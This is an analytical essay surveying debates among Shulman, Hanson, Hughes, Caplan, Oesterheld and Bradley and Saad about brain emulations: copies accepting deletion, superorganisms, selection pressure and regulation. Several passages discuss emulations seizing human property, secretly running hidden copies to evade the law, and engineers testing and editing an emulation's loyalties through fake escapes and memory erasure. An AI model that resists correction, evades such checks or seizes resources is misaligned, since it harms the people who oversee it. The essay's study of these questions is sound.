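The argument begins with how much an employer could gain by deleting workers. People work far better at some moments than at others, so a firm could save an emulation at her sharpest, start a copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy before she got tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour. The firm could also teach a skill to a thousand copies in a thousand different ways, keep the one who learned it best, and delete the rest. Both methods require copies who don't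 object to being used this way.

Shulman describes several ways a copy might come to accept its own deletion. Someone who thinks that Relation R is what matters may see little harm in being deleted if a near-identical copy goes on. Someone who thinks deletion is death might still accept it for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies would take up her projects. Self-interest could also lead copies to accept deletion. If A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become B and C, she will want B and C to care equally about each other, and she may arrange training to make sure they do.

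Competition then makes willingness to be deleted more common. Once copying has pushed wages down to the cost of computer time, even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid the others for computers, and emulations who refuse to be deleted can no longer afford to run.

Members of a superorganism could stop cooperating if they changed their minds, so Shulman imagines them agreeing to be deleted after a short time and replaced with fresh copies from the same saved file before they can diverge. Billions of such copies could staff an army or a police force whose members' opinions never changed. Shulman says such a force could protect a liberal constitution or keep a tyranny in power permanently.

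Resetting a copy would preserve its loyalties almost perfectly but ruin most of its relationships. If the clinic restarted C every night from Tuesday's file, she would never tire of her brother, but she wouldn't remember his last visit either. As he grew old, she would keep asking about the cough he had the week the file was made.

Shulman's last step is to imagine a war between two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike, but only by provoking retaliation that would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, attacking would be a disaster, because each faces a 90% chance of death. For superorganisms, Shulman argues, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the dead. If their numbers doubled every month, they would be back to full strength in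 under four months. A country that banned superorganisms might therefore find itself at the mercy of one that allowed them, so Shulman doubts that national laws alone could hold them back.

This assumes that the attackers love nothing they can't copy. Copies of Mara might accept the deletion of nine-tenths of their group and still refuse to attack, because her brother would be among the dead and nobody has a file from which to restore him.

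### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposes and brings smaller gains. Winning systems tend to enforce much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of a brain share aims more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. A mind's values may also be mixed up with everything else it has learned, which would make it hard to find and remove every divergence. They are unlikely to sit in a small separate file that engineers can check.

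Resetting also erases what the copies learn. If C spends a year on a children's ward and D spends it in surgery, there may be no way to merge them into one nurse who knows both jobs. The superorganism would have to keep restarting whichever nurse was best on average, and she would be worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of the gains without any special devotion. Before being copied, an emulation would agree to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. He says farmers long lived with something similar, since they starved if their land didn't feed them. He concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than humans do, but nothing on the scale of a civilization.

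One reader of the post added that shared values aren't enough to make a good superorganism, because the members could all share the value of putting the individual first.

The objection about learning is strong for work like nursing, where it helps to know the patients, but weaker for short, standard tasks. Shulman expects the largest gains from resetting in such tasks, and Hanson's own book has most emulations living for a few hours to do them. The contracts are also open to dispute, because a copy whose money had run out might say that somebody else had signed, much as Parfit's Backup said that somebody else had committed the crime. Hanson accepts that selection would somewhat favor emulations who go along with such deals peacefully, but thinks they would need much less devotion than a superorganism's members.

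### What 5% a generation can do

Small advantages are enough for either man's forecast. Suppose C and D each start a lineage with 1,000 members. C's descendants spend part of their income on relatives and on cleaning up the river. D's spend that money on new copies, so their lineage grows 5% faster in each generation. After *n* generations, D's lineage is 1.05 to the power of *n* times as large as C's.

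| Generations | D's lineage for each member of C's | C's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 131 | Under 1% |

C's descendants could end up just as devoted as they were at the start and far more numerous than they were then. But a randomly chosen member of the two lineages would almost certainly be one of D's descendants.

The result depends on the advantage staying the same for 100 generations, on copies inheriting spending habits exactly, and on neither lineage imitating the other. It also assumes that only money limits copying and that devotion earns nothing. That last assumption is doubtful for nurses, because patients' families might pay more for one who plainly cares about people. If the extra income closed the gap, neither lineage would outgrow the other. The 100 generations would take 2,500 years if each lasted 25 years, as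 human generations do, but a little over eight years if the lineages made new copies every month.

Regulation could change the outcome. If every lineage had the same quota of copies and used all of it, the ratio would stay at one to one. A tax on copying that cut D's advantage to 1% would leave her lineage ahead by only 2.7 to 1 after 100 generations. Limiting copying to one round a year would still lead to 131 to 1, but it would take a century, giving people time to change the rules. A quota in one country might achieve very little if D's lineage could move abroad.

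### Hughes and the law

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson had given up on regulation too easily. In an email exchange that became Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes asked how Hanson's 1994 forecast differed from "radical Social Darwinism". He thought it described a world that would eliminate uploads who wanted unions or minimum wages and keep those content with subsistence.

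Hughes proposed laws to select for other traits. They would ban working more than 50 hours a week and using drugs or chips to make workers loyal, and would require every upload to spend at least 30% of its processing time on unpaid enrichment. He also favoured limits on copying, which he argued would wrong no one because people who don't yet exist have no rights.

Hanson replied that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually start with a simple case that has little regulation and then add to it. He agreed that limits on copying could prevent selection, but only if they were severe, and he thought people would be very tempted to evade them. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal wage is $100 a year, and an upload wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Obeying the law would cost it $1,000,000 a year. Secretly using 10,000 copies of itself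 would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hughes accepted that this would take global governance. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day and had received only two tickets in ten years, but he expected surveillance to get cheaper.

Hanson's example assumes that John's copies will be loyal to him and "are not going to complain". That may be true of John's copies, since he was happy to break the law. Mara believes nobody should have to work an unpaid shift, and if she tried the same scheme, one of her 10,000 copies would probably report her to the union. The difficulty of enforcing the law therefore depends partly on who is copied and whether the copies keep that person's sense of justice.

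### Losing what makes life worth living

Nick Bostrom worried that competition might eventually remove some features of minds, among which Shulman lists happiness, humour and conscious experience. Hughes recommended Bostrom's 2004 essay on the future of human evolution to Hanson as a model, and Hanson and Hughes include a summary of its two bleak scenarios. In one, people hand over their memory and personality to outside services until very little of them is left. In the other, minds that drop everything that gives life meaning outcompete those that don't. Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single power able to restrain competition everywhere, which could be a world government, a very capable AI or even a moral code that everyone upheld.

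The danger depends on whether engineers could remove a feeling from a copy and still have a good worker. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested eliminating self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this while the rest kept working well. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes can lose much of their sense of guilt and keep their intelligence, but many of them struggle to hold down a job.

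Competition doesn't always favour minds that care less. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, pointed out that some species produce many young and abandon them, while others raise a few with care, and that either strategy can succeed in the right environment. Natural selection produced human parents' love for their children. But it is unclear what would take the place of helpless infants in a world where every worker starts as a trained adult.

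### Caplan on servants

In a review for Econlib, Caplan identifies a tension in Hanson's method. Hanson infers that emulations will behave as humans usually do, but he also says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expects employers to pick the most "robot-like" humans, hard workers with little personal life who serve without complaint. If so, findings about ordinary people's marriages and religions would be a poor guide to how emulations live.

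In a later post, Caplan argues that most emulations would effectively be slaves:

1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first control whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
3. Apart from morality and law, the only reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know what each one can do, especially if the owners can choose docile people.
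4. Copying removes that reason. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieved, and punish any other copy who did less.
5. As the economy grew, kind treatment would cost more and more, and workers selected for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Hanson argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them powerfully. Caplan isn't much troubled by this, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

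The fourth step is probably the weakest. One reader objected that if an owner checked on fast emulations once a day, a few years would pass for the workers between checks, so the owner would have to trust managers who were emulations themselves. Those managers might well sympathize with their staff. Hanson made a similar point when he compared the owners to shareholders, who have limited control over the firms they own.

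Caplan also questions Hanson's hope that emulations would respect human property, because they would run so fast that thousands of years might pass for them in one calendar year. If about 100 generations passed in that year, and each had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance of a seizure would be around 40% a year. Caplan doesn't expect one, because he thinks the emulations would be too docile.

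Hanson and Caplan agree that employers would make most of the choices about whom to copy, but disagree about whether they would want ambitious stars or obedient servants. On either forecast, a society full of team players would mostly reflect whom employers had picked. It would not show that copying had made anyone loyal, or that a copy of Mara would give up her union.

### Oesterheld's list

In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Caspar Oesterheld collects Hanson's predictions about values and adds some of his own. He expects more regulation than Hanson does and says the arguments should shift anyone's probabilities by "single percentage points at most".

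He suggests that emulations used to short-lived copies might come to think that clans matter morally and individual members don't, much as some people care more about saving a species than about saving any one animal. They might identify strongly with their jobs, since employers would create most copies to fill a particular post. Emulations would have less money to give away than rich people do today. They might also care less about protecting nature if they no longer depended on it and could visit virtual parks.

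Some of the predictions conflict. Emulations without children might be more compassionate towards outsiders, because a study that Oesterheld cites found that thinking about caring for children made people more hostile to threatening groups. But if emulations rarely suffered, they might care less about suffering. Most would have the minds of people aged 50 or more, who tend to be less keen on war, yet the farming values that Hanson predicts include being more comfortable with it. Religious people seem to be more productive but less innovative, so Oesterheld is unsure whether employers would prefer them. Nobody knows even roughly how large these opposing effects are, so nobody can confidently forecast what would happen to any one attachment.

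### Editing a copy's loyalties

Employers could try to instill the loyalties they wanted instead of waiting for competition to produce them. In Extropy, Hanson mentioned that someone might try drugs or even torture on uploads, restarting from the same file each time to see what worked. He didn't advocate this and suspected that human variety would make it unnecessary. Shulman suggests checking a copy's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. He also recommends shaping the first emulations to be benevolent, so that any superorganisms that later formed would keep more human values.

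Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine such shaping at a company called OpenMind, which builds an emulation, Emma, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. She is a composite, not a copy of any one person. When she makes a choice that the engineers dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her and test her again. They trick her into thinking she has escaped. They induce fear or stress alongside unwelcome thoughts until she stops having those thoughts, and put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals hold. By the end, she deeply holds the values they have chosen, and those values feel like her own.

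Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving her, exploiting her and destroying earlier versions of her. The wrong most relevant to loyalty is brainwashing. When Emma begins to think that humans shouldn't dominate minds like hers, the engineers delete the belief. Bradley and Saad argue that her later willingness to work can't justify her treatment, because the company produced that willingness. The company also can't easily plead self-defence, since it chose to create a mind it knew might be dangerous. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone has solved these problems, but they don't rule out that an emulation's motives could be shaped ethically, or conclude that companies should release emulations with whatever goals they happen to have.

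Parents also shape their children's loyalties without their consent, but they usually do this at least partly for the child's sake, and they can't erase a child's memory and start again whenever the child disagrees with them.

The objection to brainwashing seems even stronger for a copy of a particular person. Emma has hardly any beliefs or desires in her earliest state, but C would wake up already loving her brother, and an engineer who wanted C to work on Sundays would have to weaken that love. An employer could avoid editing anyone, and so avoid the charge of brainwashing, by copying a volunteer who was already docile. The employer might still be exploiting the copies or lying to them in tests.

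An edit for the copies' own benefit is harder to judge. Like Shulman's A, Mara might ask the clinic on Monday to make all three women who will exist on Tuesday care about each other as much as about themselves, which could spare them a bitter quarrel over her job. Mara would have agreed to the change, but C and D would have had no say. The clinic could ask them afterwards whether they minded, but the edit would influence their answers.
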